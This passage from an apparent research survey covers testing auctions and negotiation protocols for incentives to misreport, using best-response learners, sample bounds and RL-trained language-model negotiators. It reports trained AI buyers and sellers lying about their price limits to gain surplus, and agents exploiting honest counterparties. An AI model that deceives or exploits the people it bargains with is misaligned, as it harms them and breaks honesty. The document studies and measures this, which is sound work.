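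*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents that learn to exploit weak play, also reports results as a fraction of the best possible. A score of 1 means the agent exploited its opponent as fully as possible, and 0 means it did no better than baseline play. Results can then be compared across opponents with very different weaknesses.

A planted loophole is informative only if it is about as hard to find as the loopholes that matter. D'Eon and colleagues tuned proximal policy optimisation on two-bidder auctions until no bidder could gain more than 0.1 by deviating from the learned strategies. When they kept the same settings but added a third bidder, the bidders' combined gain from deviating exceeded 3 in almost every run they could check.

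Training is partly random, so a single failed run is weak evidence. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with thousands of agents, trained three best responses from different starting points. Two used different policy-gradient methods, and the third looked only one step ahead. Each got 50,000 practice runs, and the study kept the highest score. The result is still a lower bound, but it depends less on any one method's failings.

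In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) also keep several candidate responses and use the best. They found that if only the current best candidate continues to train, the others may never improve, so they train all the candidates and give more weight to the better ones. They also note that a small change in an opponent's strategy can abruptly change the best response. Finding no profitable deviation against one set of rivals is therefore weak evidence that none exists against slightly different rivals.

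People can find exploits too. In a fighting game, Ding trained learners against the highest-rated agents from five multi-agent training methods. The learners won between 88% and 100% of their games on average. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently with a simple combination of defending and well-timed low kicks.

### How many simulated deals does a measurement need?

Each simulated deal has a partly random result, so an average over a few deals is unreliable. If individual results have standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* independent results has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a margin of error *h*, the required number of deals is

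*n = (1.96 σ / h)²*

With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a margin of 0.005, this is 98², or about 9,600 deals. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

The Liar's Poker results show the effect of small samples. Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand over 100 hands against two expert human players at once, but the standard error was 0.15, so the average can't be distinguished from zero. In the two-player game, the standard error of Solly's winnings fell from about $10 per 100 hands after 100 hands to about $3 after 1,000.

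The formula applies to a single average, but the deviation gain is the difference between two. In a first-price auction this makes no difference, because truthful bidding always earns exactly zero. Elsewhere, both averages contain noise. If the learned and truthful strategies face separate random draws, their variances add up. If they face the same draws, the variance of the difference is

*σ²(difference) = σ²(learned) + σ²(truthful) − 2 × covariance*

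Using the same draws means running each deal twice, once with each strategy, while keeping everyone's types and the rivals' random choices the same. Luck that affects both strategies equally then cancels out.

For example, in the two-round second-price sale with truthful rivals, the standard deviation of a bidder's payoff is about 0.20 if the bidder is truthful and about 0.27 if the bidder loses the first round on purpose. Measuring the gain of 1/12 to within 0.005 takes about 16,900 deals for each strategy if the strategies are tested on separate random draws. It takes about 4,100 if they are tested on the same draws, because the two strategies earn the same amount in every deal where the bidder does not have the highest value. Balcan and colleagues likewise evaluate true and false reports on the same samples.

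Choosing the best of many measured strategies introduces another error. Suppose 20 strategies have no real advantage and each measurement has a margin of 0.005. If their errors are independent, the best of them will appear, by chance, to gain nearly 0.005 on average. Measuring the chosen strategy again on fresh draws removes this bias.

### What does a stronger guarantee require?

Simulating more deals makes the estimate of a learned strategy's earnings more precise, but it does not reveal strategies that the learner missed. Showing that the deviation gain is small requires an upper bound on what any strategy could earn. In small games, a program can calculate the best response exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so with linear programming. Exact calculation can also be much faster than learning. In Leduc poker, a very small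 version of poker, Timbers and colleagues report that it takes 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for their learner.

For auctions with a single round, Balcan and colleagues provide an upper bound from samples of the other bidders' types. They lay a grid over the possible types and consider every pair of a true type and a reported type on the grid. For each pair, they average the gain from misreporting over the samples, then take the largest average. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2*δ*,

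*gain ≤ largest average on the grid + 4Lw + 8k/N + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N))*

Here *N* is the number of samples, *n* the number of bidders and *w* the grid spacing. *L* is an upper bound on how fast utility changes between jumps, such as the jump when a bid becomes high enough to win. *k* is the largest number of samples whose jumps fall within a distance *w* of any one point. *d* measures the complexity of the utility functions and is 2 for a single-item first-price auction.

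The terms with *w* and *k* account for gains that fall between grid points, like the missed gain of 0.15 above. These terms are small when the grid is fine and the rivals' bids are well spread out. The last two terms account for sampling error. In several common auctions, the total error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*.

A tight guarantee needs many samples. For a first-price auction with two bidders, 9,600 samples and 95% confidence, the last two terms alone come to about 0.16. Reducing them to 0.005 would take around 15 million samples. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, which has to hold for all true and reported types at once. For first-price auctions of several items, the bound grows exponentially with the number of items.

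The theorem assumes that bidders' types are independent and that the other bidders are truthful. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, extend the method to cases where the other bidders misreport, provided their bids change neither too fast nor too slowly with their types. They also cover types that depend on each other. Balcan and colleagues had published a result for that case, but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out an error. Neither method can certify that an auction is strategy-proof, because the samples do not cover every possible set of reports.

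An outsider may not have a simulator. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) considers an advertiser who sees only how often its bids win and what it pays. The advertiser cannot rerun an auction with a different bid, so it cannot compare two bids on the same draws. It enters many auctions in each period and divides them at random into equal blocks. It bids its true value in one block and a different test bid in each of the others, then compares the average results.

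To choose the test bids, the advertiser calculates an optimistic estimate for every possible bid: its average utility so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance shrinks as the bid accumulates data. Testing the bids with the highest estimates concentrates effort on promising ones without abandoning those that have had few trials. Feng and colleagues prove that the expected error in the measured gain is at most proportional to

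*(|B|/T) × (ln T/n + √(ln T/n))*

where |*B*| is the number of possible bids, *T* the number of periods and *n* now the number of auctions per period. In a simulated advertising auction with 20 rivals, 1,000 possible bids and 1,024 auctions per period, eight blocks worked best when the advertiser's value was known. With fewer blocks, the advertiser tests fewer bids at a time, and with many more, each bid gets too few auctions.

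The proof assumes stationarity, so it does not cover a seller who raises the reserve price after a high bid.

Both methods search over single reports or bids, which becomes impractical when an auction has several rounds. With ten possible bids and ten possible prices announced after the first round, a bidder has 10 choices for the first bid and 10¹⁰ ways to assign a second bid to each possible price, or 100 billion strategies for one type. A learner can search such a space without trying every strategy, but if it finds no gain, that result carries no comparable guarantee.

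### A rule change in a clock auction

D'Eon and colleagues faced this problem when checking whether their trained bidders had reached an equilibrium in clock auctions for radio spectrum. They recommend adding up what each bidder could gain by switching to an exact best response while the others keep their learned strategies. A total of zero means the strategies are in equilibrium. The calculation is much easier if each bidder always takes its most likely action instead of choosing at random. If it is still too slow, they suggest searching a restricted set of actions or training a single learner. These methods give only lower bounds on the total gain, but they provide some evidence that the strategies are not easy to improve.

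The exact calculation was feasible with two bidders. Of 1,000 training runs, 904 reached an exact equilibrium. D'Eon and colleagues discarded the 24 runs in which the total gain exceeded 0.1 and used the rest to study a rule change.

In their example, two bidders have each been bidding for three of four small licences, which have become expensive. Each now wants to give up two small licences and bid for one large licence instead. The auctioneer will not let demand fall below supply, so it can accept only two of the four requests to drop a licence. The existing rule, "drop-by-bidder", picks a bidder at random and processes all of that bidder's requests, so one bidder completes the switch. The alternative, "drop-by-license", processes individual licences in random order. Two times in three, each bidder then drops only one small licence, which is too few for either to be allowed to bid on the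 large one.

The simplest way to predict the effect of the change is to assume that bidders always ask for whatever is most profitable at current prices. With such bidders, auctions last equally long under both rules, but drop-by-bidder raises more revenue because drop-by-license often leaves a license unsold.

The trained bidders led to the opposite conclusion about revenue. Under drop-by-license, they avoided trying to switch at the same time. When each bidder had at least three possible types, this could make the auction longer, which raised prices and revenue but lowered the total value bidders got from the licences. The simple strategy was also not an equilibrium, since the combined gain from deviating ranged from 0.18 to 3.10 in the games with seven types per bidder.

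The result did not carry over to a larger auction with a third bidder and a fifth small licence, where drop-by-bidder produced longer auctions and more revenue. D'Eon and colleagues could verify less of the result for this larger auction, because the exact calculation finished within its one-hour limit for only 46 of 100 runs, even with the more reliable of their two training methods.

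## What has to change when the mechanism is a negotiation protocol?

The rules of an auction determine who wins and what everyone pays once the bids are submitted. A negotiation protocol usually determines much less. It may specify only that the parties take turns and that a deal becomes binding when one side accepts, so whether they reach a deal, and on what terms, depends on how they respond to each other.

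The formal setup of the auction test still applies to negotiation. If the counterparty's strategy stays fixed, a learner can search for a best response as it does in the auctions of Thoma and colleagues. The state is now the learner's own value or cost plus every offer and message so far. The actions are to make an offer, accept, reject, send a message or walk away, and the reward is the profit from the deal.

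Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describe a learner of this kind that bargains over eBay listings where buyers can offer less than the list price. Training takes millions of offers, too many to make to real people, so Green and Plunkett trained a neural network on records of past negotiations to predict how people respond, and trained the learner against that network. The learner did better than people as both a buyer and a seller. As a seller, it rejected most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay more, and many such buyers then paid the full list price.

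That result shows that a learner can exploit the way people bargain. It does not measure the incentive to misreport, because nobody on eBay reports a value. Green and Plunkett compared their learner with ordinary human play, whereas the auction test compares a learner with truthful play.

### How much does the protocol decide?

In the best-known model of bargaining, from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the protocol does lead to a single outcome. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 either accepts it or rejects it and proposes another, and they alternate until they agree. Each round of delay reduces the value of a share, multiplying it by *δ₁* for player 1 and *δ₂* for player 2.

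Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. A proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless for the other side:

*1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x*

Solving these gives *x* = (1 − *δ₂*)/(1 − *δ₁δ₂*). If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 keeps about 53% of the pie. If player 2 is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, player 1 keeps about 71%. Rubinstein proves that this is the only perfect equilibrium, meaning that every other equilibrium relies on a threat that a player would not carry out.

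The answer depends on the strong assumptions that the players know each other's patience and that each reasons correctly about what the other will do. A frozen counterparty need not behave as these assumptions imply. Under the same protocol, player 1 can keep almost the whole pie if the counterparty accepts any positive share, but can do no better than concede 0.8 immediately if the counterparty insists on 0.8 in every round.

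Green and Plunkett contrast training for bargaining with training for chess. A chess program can learn by playing against itself, because a strategy that works against the best opponent also works against weaker ones. Bargaining is not zero-sum, because both sides lose if they fail to agree, and a strategy that works well against one counterparty may work badly against another.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models under an alternating-offers protocol, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers captured an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The discount factors in the prompts mattered even more, accounting for 90% of the variation in the division of gains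 that the experiment's design explained. A deviation gain measured in one such negotiation therefore depends on both the protocol and the counterparty.

### Offers, statements and free text

A bid in a sealed auction can serve as a report of the bidder's value, but an offer in a negotiation usually can't. A buyer who would pay $100 can offer $60 without claiming that the item is worth $60 to her. If she adds that $60 is the most she can pay, she has made a false claim.

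In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained AI seller told a buyer that it could not accept less than $34.99. One turn later it accepted $32.50, at a profit of $13.75. Asking for $34.99 was an ordinary high offer, but saying that it could not accept less was a lie. Automated negotiators can benefit from lying even without language models. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) found this in some negotiations between software agents with conflicting goals for arranging blocks.

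Free text also makes it hard to tell what a negotiator has done. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out that a price in a message might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Their simulator gives each language model separate commands for making offers and sending messages, so a program can compute the profit from every deal without interpreting the conversation.

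Separating offers from messages does not make the messages easier to search. A price between $0 and $100 in whole cents allows about 10,000 offers. In a single turn, a model that builds messages from 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁹⁴ different messages of twenty fragments. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try them all.

A tester could ban messages, but that changes the negotiation. When Liang and Xu restricted their agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With some Google models, the results shifted in the sellers' favour instead. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when eBay introduced messaging between human buyers and sellers. They found that sellers' messages developed in a way consistent with earlier experiments, in which reasons based on cost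 were effective and gushing messages could backfire.

Leaving the text out of the training data causes a different problem. Green and Plunkett's records showed whether a message accompanied an offer but not what it said. If polite messages lead to acceptance and rude ones to rejection, a simulated person who cannot read them will seem to accept and reject the same offer at random. Green and Plunkett also let the learner make only offers that were common in the data, because the data had no evidence of how people respond to unusual ones, such as $0. The learner therefore could not benefit from making unusual offers.

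### What counts as truthful play?

To measure a deviation gain, a tester needs a truthful strategy for comparison, and the choice of that strategy can decide the result. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a seller whose cost is uniform between 0 and 1 and who accepts any price that covers it. The buyer's best offer is 0.4, which earns 0.16 on average, as in the first-price auction with a uniform rival.

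The measured gain from manipulation for a buyer who offers 0.4 depends on how truthful play is defined. If truthful play means offering one's full value, it earns nothing, so the buyer's entire profit counts as a gain. If it means making the equilibrium offer for one's true value, the offer of 0.4 is already truthful and the gain is zero.

Offering one's full value is the more common benchmark in economics. *Bilateral trading with naive traders* (Saran, 2011) studies "naive" traders, who bid their true values or ask their true costs. The benchmark makes most sense when the price falls between the bid and the ask, because an honest trader then still makes a profit. When traders pay what they offer, the benchmark does little to distinguish ordinary bargaining from abuse.

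In negotiations with free text, another option is to let the truthful negotiator make any offer but no false statement. The return to lying is then

*max over all s of U(s, σ) − max over s without false statements of U(s, σ)*

Under this standard, a buyer who values an item at $100 can offer $60 for it but can't claim that $60 is her limit. The standard is closer to the everyday meaning of honesty, but someone must judge which statements are false. It also permits deception through offers alone, such as rejecting a generous offer to suggest that the list price is firm. A trained learner would have to solve both maximisation problems and could fall short on either.

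### Splitting the difference

One simple protocol allows a truthful baseline without these difficulties. A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed sealed-offer bargaining of this kind.

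Suppose the buyer's value is *v* and the seller truthfully asks its cost *c*, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A bid of *b* earns on average

*∫₀^b (v − (b + c)/2) dc = vb − 3b²/4*

A buyer who truthfully bids *v* earns *v*²/4. The best bid is 2*v*/3, which earns *v*²/3, so the deviation gain is *v*²/12. Shading, or bidding below one's value, helps the buyer because it lowers the price of every remaining trade, and the first trades lost as the bid falls would have earned the buyer almost nothing.

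A buyer with a value of 0.9, for example, earns 0.2025 by bidding truthfully and 0.27 by bidding 0.6. The seller loses more than the buyer gains because some worthwhile trades no longer happen. The seller's average profit falls by 5*v*²/36, from *v*²/4 to *v*²/9, while the buyer's rises by 3*v*²/36.

Sellers have the same incentive to exaggerate their costs. If values and costs are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then in one equilibrium the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 could both gain from a trade, but the buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks about 0.52, so they don't trade.

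### Why can't better rules remove the incentive?

The missed trade is not just a fault of splitting the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider any protocol for a buyer and a seller of a single object who each know only their own valuation. The valuations are independent, their ranges overlap, and every valuation within each range is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no protocol can have all of the following properties:

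- it is Bayesian incentive compatible
- it is voluntary, so nobody who knows their own valuation expects to lose by taking part
- it is self-financing, so no outsider has to put in money
- it is efficient, so the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does

Strategy-proofness, being stricter, is out of reach too.

The reason is that traders need enough profit to make honesty worthwhile, and the gains from trade are too small to provide it. In the uniform case, a buyer with value *v* trades under an efficient protocol with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *v* + *ε*, could claim a value of *v*. It would then trade just as often as the first buyer and pay the same, but each trade would be worth *ε* more to it. For honesty to be worthwhile, its profit must therefore be at least *vε* higher than the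 first buyer's. Adding up these small steps from 0 to *v* gives a profit of at least *v*²/2, or 1/6 on average over all buyers.

By the same argument, the seller must make at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6. One way to use the subsidy is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, with the outsider losing *v* − *c* on every trade. Neither side's report then affects its own price, and truthful reporting is optimal whatever the other side does.

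Adding rounds or conversation would not get around the impossibility result. Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle, under which the outcomes of any equilibrium of any protocol can be reproduced by a simpler protocol. In the simpler protocol, both parties privately tell a broker their valuations, and the broker carries out the strategies they would have used. If either party could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original negotiation, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. An impossibility proof for the simple protocols therefore also covers the complicated ones.

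The theorem does not cover every case. If the buyer is certain to value the object more than the seller does, efficient trade can be simple. For example, when every buyer's value is above 0.6 and every seller's cost is below 0.4, a fixed price of 0.5 has all four properties. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with only two possible valuations on each side. The seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is efficient. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade can be possible when how much a trader values the object depends on how much money the trader has. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study the case of two assets.

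Strategy-proof bargaining rules exist, but they leave little to negotiate. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, show that posted prices are essentially the only two-party trading rules under which each side has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. Someone sets a price in advance, and the parties trade if both accept it. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, note that the result requires the buyer to pay exactly what the seller receives, and describe a rule that relaxes this requirement and produces larger gains. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extend the result to several goods for rules that do not use chance.

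A posted price can miss many profitable trades. In the uniform case, a price of 0.5 produces trade a quarter of the time and captures 75% of the possible gains. Splitting the difference captures about 84% in the equilibrium above, even though both sides misstate their valuations. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary, self-financing protocol does better in this case. For other distributions, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that some fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

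Almost any protocol that leaves room to bargain will therefore probably have a positive deviation gain, so the useful question is how large it is. *Lying in negotiations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests looking for the bargaining solution that minimises the returns to lying. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) observes that A2A and MCP, two widely used standards for communication between AI agents, specify how agents find each other and exchange messages but guarantee nothing about strategic behaviour.

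### Protocol, victim or manipulator?

A best-response learner can help answer whether a negotiation protocol rewards manipulation, whether a particular AI agent manipulates others, and whether that agent is easy to manipulate. These three questions need separate formulas because an agent may never attempt the manipulation that a protocol rewards, and may be easy to manipulate even if it manipulates no one.

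**Can the protocol be manipulated?** The relevant quantity is the largest deviation gain over the learner's possible types and a chosen set of counterparties:

*max over v, σ and s of [ U(s, σ) − U(truthful, σ) ]*

When the price splits the difference between the bid and the ask, the most a buyer can gain by bidding untruthfully is 1/12 if the set of sellers contains only the truthful seller with uniform costs. This rises to 1/2 if the set contains every possible seller. For example, if a seller always asks for 0, a buyer with a value of 1 can bid and pay almost nothing, while a truthful bid would cost 0.5.

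**Can this frozen agent be manipulated?** Here the agent takes the counterparty's place, and the learner tries to profit from it:

*max over s of U(s, agent) − U(truthful, agent)*

A buyer with a value of 0.9 can gain 0.0675 by bidding below its value against a truthful seller, and about 0.053 against one that plays the equilibrium. Against a seller that always asks for 0.5, it can gain 0.2 by bidding 0.5 instead of 0.9, because that seller is predictable, though not truthful. This measure also includes the effects of the agent's mistakes, which better rules may not prevent. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

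**Does this agent itself manipulate?** Now the agent takes the learner's place, and both face the same counterparty. The agent's gain over truthful play, divided by the best possible gain, is the share of the opportunity that it takes:

*[ U(agent, σ) − U(truthful, σ) ] / [ max over s of U(s, σ) − U(truthful, σ) ]*

Suppose an AI buyer always bids 0.9*v* when splitting the difference with the truthful seller. It earns 0.9*v*² − 0.75 × 0.81*v*² = 0.2925*v*². That is 0.0425*v*² more than it would earn by bidding truthfully, or 51% of the available gain of *v*²/12.

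The share measures profit, not honesty. An agent that bids *v*/3 understates its value by two thirds, but it earns exactly as much as a truthful agent and so scores zero. An agent that bids even lower scores below zero. A tester should therefore look at the bids as well as the score.

A learner that misses some of the available gain makes the protocol and the frozen agent look safer than they are. But it inflates the agent's share, because the learner's gain is the denominator. If the learner found only 90% of the gain, the agent's share would rise from 51% to 57%. A share above 100% would mean that the agent had outperformed the learner, so the learner was not a best response. The share is undefined when no gain is available, as with a posted price.

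### Is equilibrium shading exploitation?

A buyer that plays the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium bids about 0.68 when its value is 0.9. Against an honest seller, this gets it 92% of the most it could gain by misreporting its value. Judged against truthful bidding, the buyer is strongly manipulative, even though economists expect a rational trader to bid this way. The agent that bids 0.9*v* would bid 0.81, which is much closer to its true value.

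One argument against calling equilibrium shading exploitation is that a trader who refuses to shade earns less. Averaged over all values, a buyer facing the equilibrium seller earns 0.070 by shading and 0.053 by bidding truthfully. Whether the label fits also depends on how the rules are written. In the uniform case, a broker could collect honest reports, arrange a trade whenever *v* is at least *c* + 1/4, and set the price at (*v* + *c* + 0.5)/3. This produces exactly the same trades and prices as the equilibrium, but each side now does best by being truthful if the other is, because the broker's rules already include the shading.

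The argument for counting shading as manipulation is that it harms honest counterparties. If both sides are truthful, each earns 0.083 on average. If both play the equilibrium, each earns 0.070, so shading leaves both worse off. A buyer that plays a best response to a truthful seller earns 0.111 and leaves the seller 0.037. An AI agent that bargains with ordinary consumers may meet many people who simply state what they want, and they lose this money whether or not the agent's strategy is an equilibrium.

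Honest traders also change what strategic traders do. Saran (2012), in *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication*, finds that when traders can talk before bidding, strategic traders misrepresent themselves less if some traders are honest. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, find that honest traders can also rule out full efficiency. When each side has two possible valuations, some settings have a fully efficient equilibrium if all traders are strategic, but not if some bid or ask their true valuations. An equilibrium computed for purely strategic traders can therefore be the wrong benchmark for a market that includes honest ones.

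A tester who wants to know whether an agent takes advantage of honest people should use truthful counterparties and a truthful baseline. To test whether an agent does anything beyond normal strategic bargaining, the equilibrium strategy is the better baseline. Against an honest seller, a buyer with a value of 0.9 earns 0.265 from equilibrium play and 0.27 from the best response, so it can beat this baseline by at most 0.005. Against an equilibrium seller, it cannot beat the baseline at all, because the equilibrium bid is already a best response.

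## What happens when a learner is trained against a language-model negotiator?

Since late 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models to bargain with other language models. Most wanted to build better negotiators, but because the other model usually stays frozen, their experiments are in effect best-response tests against an AI agent. The results mainly show whether a particular agent is easy to manipulate. They are only indirect evidence of whether the protocol rewards manipulation.

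Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that runs the same negotiation several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average.

### A buyer trained against one seller

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. They bargained over Amazon products, 802 for training and 128 for testing. Both sides saw the list price, but only the buyer knew its budget *B* and only the seller knew its cost *C*. In each of up to six rounds, each model wrote some private reasoning, a message to the other side, and a formal move such as an offer, an acceptance or an exit. If they traded at a price *P*, the buyer's reward was

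*R = (B − P) / |B − C|*

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Buying at the seller's cost earns 1, and paying the full budget earns 0. Failing to agree also earns 0. A buyer that bids over its budget or breaks the required format gets −1. For some products the cost is higher than the budget, so any trade would lose the buyer money. The absolute value keeps the reward negative in those cases, which teaches the buyer to walk away.

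Liu and colleagues describe four phases of training. Over the first 12 updates, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Between updates 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the seller often refused to trade, and the average reward stalled. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and more negotiations ended in a deal. From update 30 to update 60, it lowered them again but still reached a deal in about 90% of negotiations. Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to better persuasion. The experiment can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the offers, because the buyer learned both together.

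One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of $70, a cost to the seller of $23.24 and a buyer's budget of $56. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then truthfully gave $56 as its maximum and paid it, for a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10, went up to $25 and then offered $30, falsely claiming "I can go no higher" when it had another $26 to spend. The seller accepted, and the buyer earned a reward of 0.79, which is the $26 left in its budget divided by the $32.76 gap between the seller's cost and that budget.

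The table gives results on the test products against the training seller and against a seller not used in training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. "Share" is the buyer's share of the available surplus, *B* − *C*, on closed deals.

| Buyer | Reward, training seller | Deals | Share | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.7664 | 92.0% | 0.8385 | 0.4081 | 75.0% | 0.4081 |
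| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.0126 | 73.4% | 0.2392 | −0.2744 | 60.5% | 0.0389 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.4021 | 91.8% | 0.4380 | 0.1823 | 91.4% | 0.1823 |

Against the training seller, the trained buyer earned nearly twice as much as GPT-5.4, the best of the untrained buyers. The seller therefore concedes far more to some buyers than to others. But the trained buyer's rise from 0.0126 to 0.7664 is not a deviation gain, because the buyer was not truthful before training. About 0.10 of the rise came from learning to stay within budget. Before training, the buyer bid over its budget in 10% of negotiations, losing 1 each time, and it almost never did so afterward.

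If truthful play means always offering the full budget, the whole 0.77 is a gain. Liu and colleagues did not train a buyer that could bid low but not lie about its limit, so their experiment cannot show how much of the reward depends on lying.

### A filter on the seller's mistakes

In this experiment, the environment intercepted any reply in which the seller broke the format or offered or accepted a price below its cost, so the seller could not sell at a loss. Liu and colleagues added this filter so that the buyer would have to bargain instead of profiting from the seller's errors.

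As a result, the experiment tests the seller and the filter together. This is appropriate if the seller will always operate behind such a filter, but otherwise it hides a weakness that real buyers could exploit. In a tournament without this safeguard, Bergemann and colleagues included negotiations in which the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so no deal could benefit both. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as the seller, accepted a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations when the buyer was o3, another OpenAI model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Nobody had trained o3 to exploit these sellers, so a learner trained against them without the filter might do even better.

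### Does the strategy work on other sellers?

Liu and colleagues argue that the result against GPT-5.4 suggests "transferable strategies rather than exploiting patterns from the training distribution". The trained buyer earned more against GPT-5.4 than every untrained buyer they tried, so at least part of what it learned is useful beyond the seller it trained on. But its strategy could also exploit that training seller's particular weaknesses.

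The reward may have dropped from 0.77 to 0.41 because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller for every buyer, or because part of the trained buyer's strategy works only on Qwen3. The first explanation has some support, because the untrained GPT-5.4 buyer also earned much less against the GPT-5.4 seller. To find out how much the second contributes, a tester would have to train another learner against GPT-5.4. The original strategy would have transferred almost completely if that learner earned 0.45, but would have captured less than half of the available reward if it earned 0.90.

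The figures for the second seller are also inconsistent. A failed negotiation earns 0, so the average reward should roughly equal the deal rate times the share. This holds against the training seller, where GPT-5.4's figures multiply to 0.918 × 0.4380 = 0.402 and the trained buyer's multiply to 0.771, close to its reward of 0.766. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer's reward and share are both 0.4081, which is possible only if it closed every deal, but it closed 75%. Either the share is correct and the reward should be about 0.31, or the reward is correct and the share on closed deals should be about 0.54.

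Perhaps Liu and colleagues averaged one of the columns over a different set of negotiations. The same mismatch appears in some of their other tests. The trained buyer ranks first with either figure, but the lower one, 0.31, weakens the evidence for transfer. It is 40% of what the buyer earned against the training seller. GPT-5.4's reward, corrected in the same way, falls to 41% of its earlier level, so training would not have helped the buyer keep a larger share of its reward against a new seller.

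Changing the seller's prompt can matter more than changing the model. Liu and colleagues added a short paragraph of instructions to the Qwen3 seller's prompt. The trained buyer earned 0.70 when the seller was told to beg, 0.50 when it was told to insult the buyer, and only 0.12 when it was told to refuse almost every offer. A measurement of exploitability therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt.

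*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a follow-up, froze the trained buyer and trained a new seller to bargain with three copies of it. Each copy had a different budget, and the seller could send a limited number of messages. The seller's reward was its profit as a fraction of the gap between list price and cost, or −1 if it broke its instructions. Over 72 updates, the reward rose from about −0.27 to 0.55.

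The first 0.27 came from learning not to sell below cost, so that gain is not evidence about the buyers. After that, the seller learned to find the buyer with the largest budget and charge it more. By the end, 97% of its deals were with that buyer. A negotiator trained to exploit one opponent can therefore still concede a lot to another. However, the seller could choose among three buyers, and the environment fixed their opening offers and blocked bids over budget, so the result does not show how much the same buyer would lose in a one-to-one negotiation.

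### Trust-and-Split

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, designed a game in which lying and greed are easier to recognise. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message and then asks for some number of coins. If the requests are *p* and *q*, the first player gets

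*10p / max(10, p + q)*

coins, and the second gets the same with *q* on top. The players see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

The players do best jointly when both are honest about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins. Each player then earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, averaging 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

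Suppose a learner faces a player that is always honest, believes what it hears, and shares in this way. The payoff rule gives these averages per round:

| Learner's strategy | Learner | Honest player |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, and shares | 50 | 50 |
| Honest about its hand, but always asks for everything | 52.5 | 25 |
| Always claims the winning hand and asks for everything | 55 | 0 |

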